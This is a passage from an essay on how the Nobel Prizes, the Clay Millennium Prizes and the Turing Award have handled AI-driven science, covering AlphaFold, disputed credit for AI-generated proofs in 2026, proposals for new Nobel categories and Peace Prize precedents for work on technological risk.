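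A single competition might have overstated the system's accuracy, so its designers also tested it on 3,144 protein chains whose structures had appeared after the training data ended. They excluded proteins that closely resembled anything in the training set. The median error rose to 1.46 ångströms, still close to the width of an atom. The team ran this test itself, but anyone could repeat it once DeepMind had released the code.

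AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape without explaining why the protein takes it, as The Hindu's *Tools to design proteins, predict structure win 2024 chemistry Nobel* (2024) pointed out. Anfinsen's successors had hoped to understand folding as well as predict the result. Nobel's will doesn't require such understanding for the chemistry prize, since it allows a prize for an "improvement".

### Designing new proteins

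Baker received his half of the prize for work on the reverse problem, finding a sequence that folds into a given shape. In the late 1990s he had written a prediction program called Rosetta, which did well at CASP in 1998. His group then used it in reverse. They drew a protein with a structure unknown in nature, and Rosetta searched known structures for short fragments resembling parts of it. The program adjusted the fragments to lower the energy of the whole protein and proposed a sequence.

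To test the proposal, the group put a gene for the sequence into bacteria, which made the protein. They then measured its structure with X-rays and found that it almost exactly matched the one they had drawn. The protein, which they called Top7, has 93 amino acids, and Baker published it in 2003. His laboratory has since designed particles for an influenza vaccine that worked in animals, and proteins that bind to the opioid fentanyl.

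Strictly speaking, only half of the chemistry prize was for work that used AI. Scientific American noted that the work behind Baker's half did not use machine learning. He added a newer kind of neural network to Rosetta only after seeing AlphaFold2's results in 2020.

Wendy Hall, the computer scientist who blamed the physics award on the lack of a computing prize, told Reuters that the science behind both 2024 awards deserved a Nobel but that she considered the categories "dubious". Her objection is weaker for chemistry, because Anfinsen, Kendrew and Perutz had already won chemistry prizes for work on the same subject, and chemists had set CASP, the test that AlphaFold2 passed. CASP may also explain why Hassabis and Jumper waited only four years for their prize while Hopfield waited 42, since it provided independent evidence that AlphaFold2 worked before the team published its method.

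### Two laureates and 34 authors

The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2 has 34 authors. Jumper is listed first and Hassabis last, the positions biologists usually give to the main contributor and the head of the group. The Academy's choice of these two follows that convention, and its account of how they led the redesign supports the choice. The other 32 authors received no share. The Academy could not have added anyone else from DeepMind, because the statutes allow only three laureates and Baker was the third.

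David Jones, a bioinformatician at University College London who worked with DeepMind on the first AlphaFold, spread the credit even more widely. He told Scientific American that he saw no "radical change in the underlying science" and that the team's achievement was in combining existing ideas so well. Other researchers were already using related protein sequences to find which positions in a protein touch, and some had even fed this information to neural networks.

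Jumper did not really dispute this. He said at DeepMind's press briefing that the team hadn't just "pressed the AI button", but had looked for ways to build what the community knew about proteins into the design of the network. He also acknowledged the work behind the Protein Data Bank, saying each entry in it was "years of effort from someone".

Jones is right about the ingredients. But every serious team at CASP14 could use the same public sequences and structures, and the next best team had about three times AlphaFold2's error. Combining the ingredients well was evidently the difficult step in 2020, and that justifies a prize for the people who led it. It is weaker support for the claim that these two people solved the folding problem. The network would have had almost nothing to learn from without the thousands of experimenters who filled the Protein Data Bank, and a prize limited to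 three people can't include them.

### Google and the universities

Hassabis and Jumper worked for Google, and Hinton had left the company only in 2023. Reuters reported that the awards had started a debate over Google's dominance in research, because large technology companies had used their profits to outpace universities in AI. Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who had questioned Hinton's award, called for more public investment. He complained that much of the companies' effort goes into selling chatbots and advertisements, and called much of it "very unscientific".

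The physics prize is poor evidence of Google's dominance, because Hinton did the work in the 1980s, decades before he joined the company. The chemistry prize is better evidence. Baker's university group had worked on predicting protein structures since the 1990s but finished far behind DeepMind. Money for computing was probably part of the reason. As a doctoral student, Jumper had devised simpler ways to simulate proteins because his university was short of computing capacity.

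Discover Magazine's *Machine learning cracked the protein folding problem and won the 2024 Nobel* contrasts AlphaFold with earlier prizes, whose winners often founded companies but had not done the prizewinning research at one. This holds for many laureates, but Kary Mullis, who won the 1993 chemistry prize for a method of copying DNA, invented it at Cetus, a biotechnology company.

Public and private research are also hard to separate in this case. DeepMind trained the system on an archive funded mostly with public money, then made the code available to anyone. By October 2024, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold2. If a company had kept such a system to itself, the complaint about dominance would be much stronger.

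In NYU's *The AI Nobel Prizes could change the focus of research*, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at the university, warned that academics might choose easy simulations with AI over difficult fundamental work, because "scientists follow the path of least resistance". He also cautioned computer scientists against confidently applying AI to fields they don't understand. He gave no data for the first warning, but AlphaFold2 shows why it matters. If biologists measured fewer structures because prediction is easier, future systems would have less training data and tests like CASP would be harder to run.

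### A proof from 10,000 agents

People designed AlphaFold2, chose its data and explained how it worked. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An AI system had done much more of the intellectual work in this case. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each.

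OpenAI described the work in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and they set a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many cooperating agents, copies of the system that could use tools and message each other. One group of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related question about fluids without friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this result and passed useful ideas between groups.

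A group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start, having exchanged 2.7 million messages. A second model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

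The central idea had come from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years building flows out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is well behaved, but together they break down. Their method allows an outside force to push the fluid, and the prize problem requires that force to be smooth. They could make each layer's force smooth, but not the combined force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story.

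Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of a similar result, breakdown for a frictionless fluid with a smooth force. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about their work, and OpenAI acknowledges that they proved the frictionless result first.

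Buckmaster also wanted to know whether OpenAI's system had benefited from what he and Alpöge had typed into its products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. But it "cannot rule out" that data from their use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped improve its models. It calls this unlikely and says the proofs differ significantly. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck would not answer his question about training data. Nobody has shown that the model learned anything from the pair's drafts, and outsiders cannot check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identified the wider problem of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

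### What the Clay rules allow

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), no one can send in a solution anyway. The institute watches for solutions that have passed several tests:

- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has printed the solution, though Clay may relax this condition if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.
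- At least two years have gone by since then.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
- The solution is complete and answers the official problem.

Posting a proof on a company's website does not normally start the two-year waiting period. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof in December 2026, Clay could not have paid the prize before December 2028.

Under the rules, "any person" may be eligible, apart from Clay's own insiders, and several solvers "or their heirs" may divide a prize. This wording clearly refers to human beings, so the model itself could not win. The candidates would be the people who built the model or those who directed its agents. Another rule is more helpful here than anything in the Nobel statutes. It requires Clay to pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and allows it to name their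 authors in the citation or include them in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could therefore share a prize for a proof they did not write. If Clay cannot settle who deserves the credit, it may give no prize at all.

Checking the proof has also been harder than the Lean code suggested. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the code does not match OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* says Hansen believes the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters for a prize because a journal's referees read the paper.

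Some mathematicians may also regard the outside force as a loophole. Scientific American explained that OpenAI had solved the problem as Clay wrote it, though many experts picture a fluid that breaks down with nothing pushing it. Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed exactly that in November. By then there were several claims on the Millennium problems:

| Claim | Announced in 2026 by | Latest reported state, November 2026 |
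|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | Software has checked the code, but the written proof differs from it |
| Yang–Mills theory, existence only | OpenAI, 26 October | Five outside physicists accept the code; OpenAI has not released the written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude, 20 November | No outsider has reported confirming that the code states the real problem |
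| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November | The authors have not released a numerical certificate that the proof needs |

The Yang–Mills claim cannot win as it stands. The problem asks for proof that a theory behind particle physics is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's proof covers only the first part. The physicists who accepted it on 10 November checked that the code matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s.

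The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, is the most awkward case for credit because Alpöge, who announced the proof, cannot fully explain it. He says he chose the approach and Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He warned that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

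Reports on the proof's status conflict. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. Three days later the same outlet wrote that nobody beyond the authors had yet reported confirming that the statement at the top of the code is the real hypothesis. Until someone does, it is safer to call the result a claim. If it holds, Alpöge, as a person, may be eligible. Clay's rules don't require a winner to understand every step, though the mathematicians who must accept the proof will probably want someone to understand it fully.

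On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof, many of them with Lean code. The company warned that results without such code could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London later that month complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that were almost impossible for people to follow. General acceptance is a sensible test for one famous proof, but mathematicians don't have time to give hundreds of proofs two years of scrutiny at once.

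### Claude and the Copenhagen group

A similar dispute over credit arose in biology. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions). A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in the New York Times.

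If the group's account is right, its case is more direct than Buckmaster's, since the researchers say they gave their findings to the system later credited with the discovery. Anthropic's word "helped" allows for their work, but a prize committee couldn't tell from it how much of the discovery was new when Claude contributed. The committee would need dated records of what the researchers entered and what Claude returned, which neither the Clay rules nor the Nobel statutes require candidates to provide.

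### The science prizes of 2025 and 2026

Some of the critics of the 2024 awards feared that AI would take over the science prizes. This has not happened so far. The laureates of the next two years, with those for 2026 from CityNews' *A list of this year's Nobel Prize winners* (2026), were:

| Field | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis, for quantum effects in an electrical circuit | Francis Halzen, for detecting neutrinos in Antarctic ice |
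| Chemistry | Susumu Kitagawa, Richard Robson and Omar Yaghi, for porous materials called metal–organic frameworks | Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai, for reactions that favour one of two mirror-image molecules |
| Medicine | Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi, for how the body restrains its immune system | Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel, for switching brain cells on and off with light |

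None of the six prizes was for AI. Halzen's comes closest, but only because researchers have used neural networks to analyze his detector's data. Two years are too few to show a trend. The 2026 decisions are also not evidence of how the committees view the autumn's mathematical claims, because nominations had closed months earlier and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

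## The requests for new Nobel categories and the missing computing prize

Nobel left mathematics out of his will, along with most of the sciences people now study. Campaigners asked the Nobel Foundation for new categories in 2009 and 2025. The Foundation had set a precedent by accepting a prize in economics in 1968, but it refused both requests. Neither campaign asked for a computing prize, but the Foundation's replies suggest how it would treat such a request.

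### The economics prize of 1968

Sveriges Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, marked its 300th anniversary in 1968 by giving the Nobel Foundation money for a yearly prize in economic sciences in memory of Alfred Nobel. Lindbeck (2007), in *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, describes the bank's commitment as "in perpetuity". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chooses the winners by the same principles as for physics and chemistry, and made the first award in 1969. According to the Riksbank's *Economics prize*, the bank pays the prize money itself and matches the amount of a Nobel Prize. The economics prize therefore takes no money from the prizes in the five fields named in Nobel's will.

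When the Nobel Foundation discussed a proposal for an economics prize on 26 April 1968, the rector of Karolinska Institutet opposed it, and the Norwegian committee that awards the Peace Prize expressed serious misgivings. This account comes from the lawyer Peter Nobel, a great-grandnephew of Alfred Nobel, whose statement appears in English in Transcend Media Service's *The Nobel Family Dissociates Itself from the Economics Prize* (2010). He suggests that the Foundation agreed under pressure, because the head of the Riksbank had close contacts in the government and the Foundation wanted to keep its tax privileges. He gives no evidence for this motive, and he was campaigning against the prize when he wrote.

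The Nobel family gave only limited consent. Three days before the meeting, the Foundation's director consulted three family members. They said the award should not become "like a sixth Nobel Prize", but that they might accept one that stayed clearly separate. In May the eldest of the family, 87-year-old Martha Nobel, approved it in writing on the condition that all official documents kept it apart from the Nobel Prizes. She told a nephew that it was all prearranged and impossible to oppose.

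Most people call the award the Nobel Prize in economics, although its official name distinguishes it from the original Nobel Prizes. Its winners receive it at the same Stockholm ceremony as the science laureates. In 2001, four great-grandchildren of Alfred Nobel's brother Ludvig called for the award to stop using the Nobel name, as Dawn reported. They argued that Nobel would have put economics in his will if he had wanted such a prize.

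Deutsche Welle's *The Nobel Prize needs a makeover, scientists say* (2009) reports that the Nobel Foundation's board resolved after 1968 "not to accept any further additions". In Times Higher Education's *Science makes sense, but let's abandon peace*, one scientist asked why the Foundation could add economics and nothing else. Michael Sohlman, the Foundation's executive director at the time, said in the same article that the Academy had agreed to administer the economics prize but that the Foundation envisaged no more. This is a board policy with no basis in Nobel's will, so a later board could reverse it.

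### The letter of 2009

In September 2009 New Scientist published an open letter to Sohlman from ten scientists and engineers whom the magazine had brought together. One of its reporters, Jim Giles, told Deutsche Welle that he and his colleagues heard the same complaints about outdated prizes every year and wanted to combine them into something harder to ignore. The signatories included the biologist E. O. Wilson, the former British chief scientific adviser David King, and Tim Hunt, who had shared the 2001 medicine prize.

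Bagley, in *Nobels ripe for overhaul?*, reported what they wanted:

- a Nobel Prize for the global environment, which could reward work against climate change or the loss of species
- a Nobel Prize for public health, which could reward the reduction or eradication of a disease
- a broader medicine prize covering all the life sciences, including ecology, neuroscience and psychology

The two new prizes would reward the application of science, and organisations could win them as well as individuals. As their main example, the signatories wrote that if the World Health Organization eradicated malaria, the achievement might not qualify for any existing prize.

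Marcus Storch, the chairman of the Foundation's board, replied at the award ceremony that December. In *Opening Address*, Storch (2009) called the question of whether the prizes could keep up with science "perfectly legitimate" and defended the existing categories. He said the committees had already honoured work on the subjects that Nobel could not have foreseen, recognising climate change through the chemistry and peace prizes and HIV/AIDS through the 2008 medicine prize. Over the previous 30 years, 12 people had won for neuroscience and 17 for genetics. Storch also credited the many scientists abroad who advise the committees on what deserves a prize.

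On malaria, Storch relied on the wording of Nobel's will, which asks for a discovery, an invention or an improvement in the sciences and for the best "work" only in literature and peace. He said eradicating malaria would be an application of discoveries, not itself a discovery. The scientific bodies had never used their right to honour organisations, and Storch thought this was very likely because they had read the will carefully. He added that the prize-awarding bodies apparently still shared Nobel's view that creative individuals, rather than institutions, make discoveries.

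His figures are good evidence of flexibility in neuroscience and genetics, but he did not mention ecology, which the ten scientists had also listed. His climate example from chemistry was presumably the 1995 prize for research on the ozone layer, which is a different problem from climate change. The Academy later strengthened his case when it gave half of the 2021 physics prize to Syukuro Manabe and Klaus Hasselmann for modelling the Earth's climate.

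Storch's argument about malaria would not exclude most achievements in computing. A programming language or a learning method is an invention, and Nobel allowed the physics prize to reward inventions. Whether its inventor qualifies depends only on whether the invention counts as physics, which it usually does not.

Sohlman was blunter than Storch. "We have quite enough prizes", he said in AFP's *'Narrow' Nobel Prize categories stir debate* (2010), adding that the categories reflect Nobel's own interests and that newer prizes can cover other fields. According to Softpedia, he had told BBC radio the previous autumn that the categories are fixed but "the substance covered is developing and moving". King complained on the same programme that the Peace Prize had become "a kind of catch-all" for good work that fitted nowhere else.

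In *The Nobel Prizes* (2009), the Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who had shared the 1999 physics prize, urged the committees to refuse. He thought the signatories had confused making a discovery with doing something good for humanity. He considered the economics prize a mistake that nobody could now undo, and thought additions would continue until there was a Nobel Prize for stamp collecting. He recommended that people who want a new prize give it its own name and wait for its winners to earn it a reputation, as mathematicians had done with the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize.

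't Hooft also claimed that the Nobel Prizes owe their prestige to their past laureates and not to the name. The economics prize counts against this view, because it began in 1969 with no past laureates and would probably be much less famous if the Riksbank had named it after itself. Peter Nobel thought the name mattered, and called the prize an unparalleled example of "successful trademark infringement".

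Larry Brilliant, an epidemiologist who signed the letter, cited the economics prize as a precedent. "They have violated the will before", he told AFP, and he asked why the Foundation could not do so again for global health. The economics prize does not strictly violate the will, because the Riksbank pays for it and the Foundation insists that it is not a real Nobel Prize. But Brilliant still had a practical point, because the Foundation and the Academy had shown that they could run an extra prize with a donor's money, so they can't say that Nobel's will makes it impossible.

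Hunt had signed the letter, but he told AFP that the categories were fine because the committees "exercise extreme ingenuity to get around" their narrowness. He objected instead to the limit of three people per prize, which he thought could exclude a discovery made by many people.

### The climate prize offer

Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its income to plant trees, offered €1 million for a Nobel Prize in Climate and Planetary Health on 10 December 2025, the day of that year's award ceremony. It had deposited the money with a notary in Berlin and wanted the first award to follow within a year. Ecosia's *Our €1M offer to create a Climate Nobel Prize* cites the economics prize as a precedent and asks the Nobel Foundation to run the new prize under Nobel rules. The company promised not to influence nominations or the choice of winners, but it proposed three categories: effective policy,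 the spread of climate innovations through markets, and work that unites people with different views.

The money was a weak part of the offer. One million euros is about the value of a single Nobel Prize, and Good Good Good's *Activists offer $1M to create first-ever Climate Nobel Prize* reported that it would cover only the first award. The article also reported that Ecosia was open to paying for longer and hoped other institutions would help. The Riksbank, by contrast, had made a permanent commitment.

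The Foundation rejected the request about a week later. According to Table.Media's *Nobel Foundation* (2025), its reason was that Nobel's will includes no climate award. That reason alone would also have ruled out the economics prize, so the policy the board adopted after 1968 explains the refusal better. A request for a computing prize would probably get the same answer, since Nobel did not mention computing either.

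### What a computing prize would require

The Nobel Foundation could create a computing prize either by making computing a full Nobel category and paying for it from Nobel's estate, or by accepting a memorial prize from a donor, as it did for economics.

A full category would conflict with the will, which tells the Foundation to divide the income into five equal parts. If six fields shared the money that now pays five prizes of 12 million kronor, each would get 10 million. The Foundation would also have to change its statutes. Under §23 any prize-awarding body can propose an amendment, as can the Foundation's board or the trustees whom the prize-awarding bodies elect. The prize-awarding bodies then vote, with five votes among them:

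| Body | Votes |
|---|---|
| Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences | 2 |
| Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet | 1 |
| Swedish Academy | 1 |
| Norwegian Nobel Committee | 1 |

The board may not adopt a proposal with fewer than three votes. The Academy of Sciences therefore needs only one other body's support, while the other three bodies can outvote it only if they all agree. If a change affects the interests of only one body, that body must also approve it, so the others probably could not force the Academy to judge a computing prize. A body that fails to reply within four months does not hold up the decision. Even if a proposal receives all five votes, the board must still vote on the amendment under Swedish law on foundations. §23 covers amendments to the statutes and does not mention changes to Nobel's will, so a full category might need more than these votes.

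A memorial prize avoids much of this. The economics prize has its own statutes, which the Swedish government approved in December 1968. Under the Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the Prize in Economic Sciences*, the bank's money pays for both the award and the Foundation's administrative costs, and the Foundation keeps any remainder for later years. A donor who wanted a computing prize would need the board to abandon its policy against new prizes and the Academy to take on more judging.

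The donor would also need much more money than Ecosia offered. From 2006 the Riksbank gave the Foundation 6.5 million kronor a year for administration. Adding a prize of 12 million kronor brings the total to 18.5 million a year. A fund earning 3% a year above inflation would need about 620 million kronor, or roughly $62 million, to pay this forever.

A large technology company could easily afford that, but it would have a conflict of interest if its own researchers were candidates. Google DeepMind, for example, employed two of the 2024 chemistry laureates. A promise like Ecosia's to stay out of the selection would help, but it would probably not satisfy critics who already worry about Google's influence on research. A foundation or a government would be a safer donor.

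### The arguments over a computing category

After winning the physics prize, Hinton told the New York Times that his and Hopfield's work "would clearly be more appropriate" for a Nobel Prize in computer science, according to Mindplex's *AI researchers win Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry* (2024). He took the lack of one as a hint that somebody should create it. In Fortune's *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics* (2024), he said that such a prize would be nice but that he imagined it would be "pretty difficult to create one".

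Wendy Hall went further than Hinton, saying in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint that the lack of a computing prize had distorted the 2024 outcome and led to the physics award. She said the committee had been "very creative" because it did not want to miss out on AI.

Her claim holds up well for physics. The Academy had to choose work with roots in physics, so it cited the Boltzmann machine and not backpropagation. A computing committee could have honoured backpropagation directly, and the physics prize could have gone to a physicist. The chemistry prize would probably have been the same, since AlphaFold2 solved a problem that chemists had set.

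The blog Computational Complexity (2024) argues that one can't infer anything from Nobel's silence on computing, because he signed his will before Alan Turing was born and before anyone had developed a theory of computation. The post also denies that computing is part of physics. It argues that information can exist without matter and energy, because the set of prime numbers could never fit into a finite universe. If this is right, the physics committee can't do justice to the whole of computing, however broadly it reads its field.

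Opponents can accept all of that and still prefer the present arrangement. Nomial's *Artificial Intelligence Didn’t Deserve the Physics Nobel Prize* argues that computer science grew out of mathematics and electrical engineering, with physics playing at most a minor part. It concludes that computing should keep to its own prizes, including the one Hinton had already won. This would answer the complaint of physicists who lost their prize for a year, but only if the Academy stops giving the physics prize for work like Hinton's, which is hardly certain after 2024.

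Paul Sjöblom, a historian at the Nobel Museum in Stockholm, was sympathetic to new fields but told AFP that extra prizes could lower the status of the others. This is hard to test because only one prize, economics, has been added. It has not obviously damaged the physics prize in more than fifty years, but nobody knows what ten additions would have done. The Foundation would also struggle to explain why computing deserved a prize when ecology and mathematics did not.

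A computing prize under the existing Nobel rules would not resolve Hunt's complaint, because at most three people could share it. The AlphaFold2 paper has 34 authors, and dozens or hundreds of people build a modern language model, so most contributors would still be left out.

### Computing under other names

If the committees are as flexible as Storch said, computing may not need a category. Several people had won for work connected with computers before 2024:

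| Prize | Laureates | Work that won | Connection with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, 1978 | Herbert Simon | How people in organisations make decisions | He was also a founder of AI |
| Chemistry, 1998 | Walter Kohn and John Pople | Ways to calculate how electrons behave in molecules | Pople put such methods into a widely used program |
| Physics, 2000 | Jack Kilby (half of the prize) | The integrated circuit | Every modern computer contains such circuits |
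| Chemistry, 2013 | Martin Karplus, Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel | Models of large molecules and their reactions | Computers carry out the simulations |

Economists had usually assumed that people choose the best available option. Simon argued that managers lack the time and information to do this and instead accept the first option that is good enough. He also studied decision-making by writing programs that imitated it. In 1956 he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw created Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic and was one of the first AI programs. Simon and Newell received the 1975 Turing Award, partly for their work on AI. The Academy gave Simon the economics prize three years later for his research on decision-making within economic organisations, and its citation did not mention AI.

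Kilby's award is the best example of a physics prize for an invention. In 1958, as a new engineer at Texas Instruments, he built a working circuit from a single piece of semiconductor. Engineers had previously wired separate parts together. Robert Noyce developed a more practical version soon afterwards, but he died in 1990 and the rule against posthumous prizes excluded him. The choice of category was easy to defend because Kilby's circuit depends on the physics of semiconductors.

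The chemists won because they made difficult calculations manageable. An exact quantum calculation for an enzyme with thousands of atoms would take far too long. Karplus, Levitt and Warshel showed that chemists can use quantum theory for the few atoms taking part in a reaction and much simpler classical physics for the rest. They used clever computing to understand chemistry, just as AlphaFold2 was built to find the shapes of proteins.

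Storch's claim therefore holds for one kind of computing, where the result belongs to another science or the machine itself is an achievement in physics. Before 2024 nobody had won a Nobel Prize for the theory of computation, a programming language or the design of the internet, and Turing never won one. The award to Hopfield and Hinton went further than the earlier ones because it honoured computing methods not tied to one scientific problem, though the Academy still had to argue that they came from physics. Researchers whose methods don't come from physics can't count on similar recognition.

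### Does the Turing Award fill the gap?

The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists, has given the Turing Award every year since 1966, when Alan Perlis won it. According to Wikipedia, the youngest winner was Donald Knuth, who won in 1974 at age 36. Since 2014 winners have received $1 million, with financial support from Google. That is close to the value of a Nobel Prize, which is about $1.21 million in 2026.

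The Turing Award has repeatedly recognised AI research. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award for the breakthroughs that made deep neural networks a central part of computing. The Association for Computing Machinery cited Hinton for work including backpropagation and the Boltzmann machine. Bengio and LeCun did not receive the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, although their work is at least as close to today's AI systems as Hopfield's.

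Computing has its own prize, the Turing Award, but its pioneers may wait about as long for it as Hopfield did for his Nobel. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the 2024 award for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They had begun that work around 1980.

The latest Turing Award went to Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, who used quantum mechanics to design a secure way to send messages (Banks, 2026, *Quantum physicists Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard win $1m Turing Award*, Physics World). The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS members receive Turing Award for quantum cryptography* places their field where physics and computer science meet. Physicists could claim a share in the computing prize seventeen months after computer scientists had a share in the physics prize, so the boundary that Nomial wants to defend is not very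 clear.

The Turing Award gets less public attention than the Nobel Prize, and both Physics World and the National Academy of Sciences explain it to readers as the "Nobel Prize in Computing". The difference also affects universities. Storch pointed out that Shanghai Jiao Tong University's well-known university ranking counts Nobel Prizes. It also counts Fields Medals but not Turing Awards, so a Turing Award winner doesn't improve a university's score in that part of the ranking.

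Hinton and Simon are the only people who have won both prizes. Hinton had held the Turing Award for more than five years when he won the Nobel in 2024. Even so, he told the New York Times that the Nobel would probably make people take him more seriously when he warns about the dangers of AI, according to Mindplex.

That may be a reason for caution about a computing Nobel as well as an argument for one. Friedrich Hayek, who shared the 1974 economics prize, said at the Nobel banquet that he would have advised against creating it. He argued that other physicists soon correct a physicist who talks nonsense, but an economist mostly influences politicians, journalists and the public, who are less able to judge. AI researchers now speak to the same audience, and Turing Award winners disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is. A Nobel Prize would draw attention to whichever of them won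 it without showing that they were right about the risks.

Other donors have taken 't Hooft's advice and founded prizes under their own names. The Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, a British award worth £500,000, went to seven people in 2025 for their work on modern machine learning. Hinton, Hopfield, Bengio and LeCun shared it with Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of a huge collection of labelled images for training and testing networks, and with Jensen Huang and Bill Dally of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI. A Nobel committee would have had to leave out at least four of them. Another of the newer awards, the Pritzker Prize in AI and Science, is specifically for the use of AI in research.

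## The Peace Prize and AI risk

A Nobel Prize for computing would mostly honour people who make AI systems more capable. The Peace Prize is the only existing category that could reward someone for preventing harm from those systems. Nobel intended it for work towards fraternity between nations, smaller armies and peace congresses, and he wrote those criteria half a century before the first electronic computers. But the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which chooses the winner, has interpreted them broadly before, and it often gives the prize to organisations. It has not yet given the prize for work on AI risks.

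### Five precedents

The closest precedents are five awards to people who warned about a danger that science had created or uncovered. The table dates the nuclear danger from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and the climate danger from the 1980s, when, the committee later said, global warming seemed to be merely an interesting hypothesis.

| Year | Laureate | What the committee rewarded | Time since the danger appeared |
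|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War | Telling the public what a nuclear war would do | 40 years |
| 1995 | Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences | Efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in politics and eventually abolish them | 50 years |
| 2007 | Al Gore and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Building up and spreading knowledge of man-made climate change | About 20 years |
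| 2017 | International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) | Work towards a treaty banning nuclear weapons | 72 years |
| 2024 | Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors | Testimony that nobody must use nuclear weapons again | 79 years |

The physicians' organisation was only five years old when it won. American and Soviet doctors had founded it together, and they used medical evidence to argue that health services would collapse in a nuclear war and that nobody could protect the population. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1985) praised them for spreading "authoritative information" and so increasing public opposition to nuclear weapons. In *Award ceremony speech*, the committee's chairman, Aarvik (1985), quoted Nobel's clause on peace and argued that brotherhood and disarmament are "two aspects of the same issue". On that reading, doctors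 who cooperated across the Cold War divide served both brotherhood and disarmament. Aarvik added that the committee did not see it as its duty to evaluate concrete proposals for disarmament.

Rotblat was a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project and left in 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not build one. He then spent decades leading the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought together scientists and decision-makers from rival countries since 1957, mostly out of public view. In *Award ceremony speech*, Sejersted, the chairman in 1995, again took Nobel's conditions for peace to be disarmament and fraternity. He did not argue that the conferences were also peace congresses, though they might have qualified. He said Pugwash's message was that scientists must fight the harmful consequences of earlier discoveries and "assess in advance the consequences of new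 ones". The second duty also describes much AI safety research.

The 2007 prize broadened the category most. Mjøs (2007), in *Award ceremony speech*, explained why work on the climate deserved a peace prize without quoting Nobel's will. He said that the committee had always had "a broad approach to peace". In his view, peace includes "human security", which means protecting individuals from hunger, disease and natural disasters as well as from violence. He also argued that climate change can cause wars. He called the fighting in Darfur part of the first "climate war", as the spreading desert there had driven nomads onto farmland. A news report on Access Online (2007) noted that the award expanded the committee's interpretation of peacemaking.

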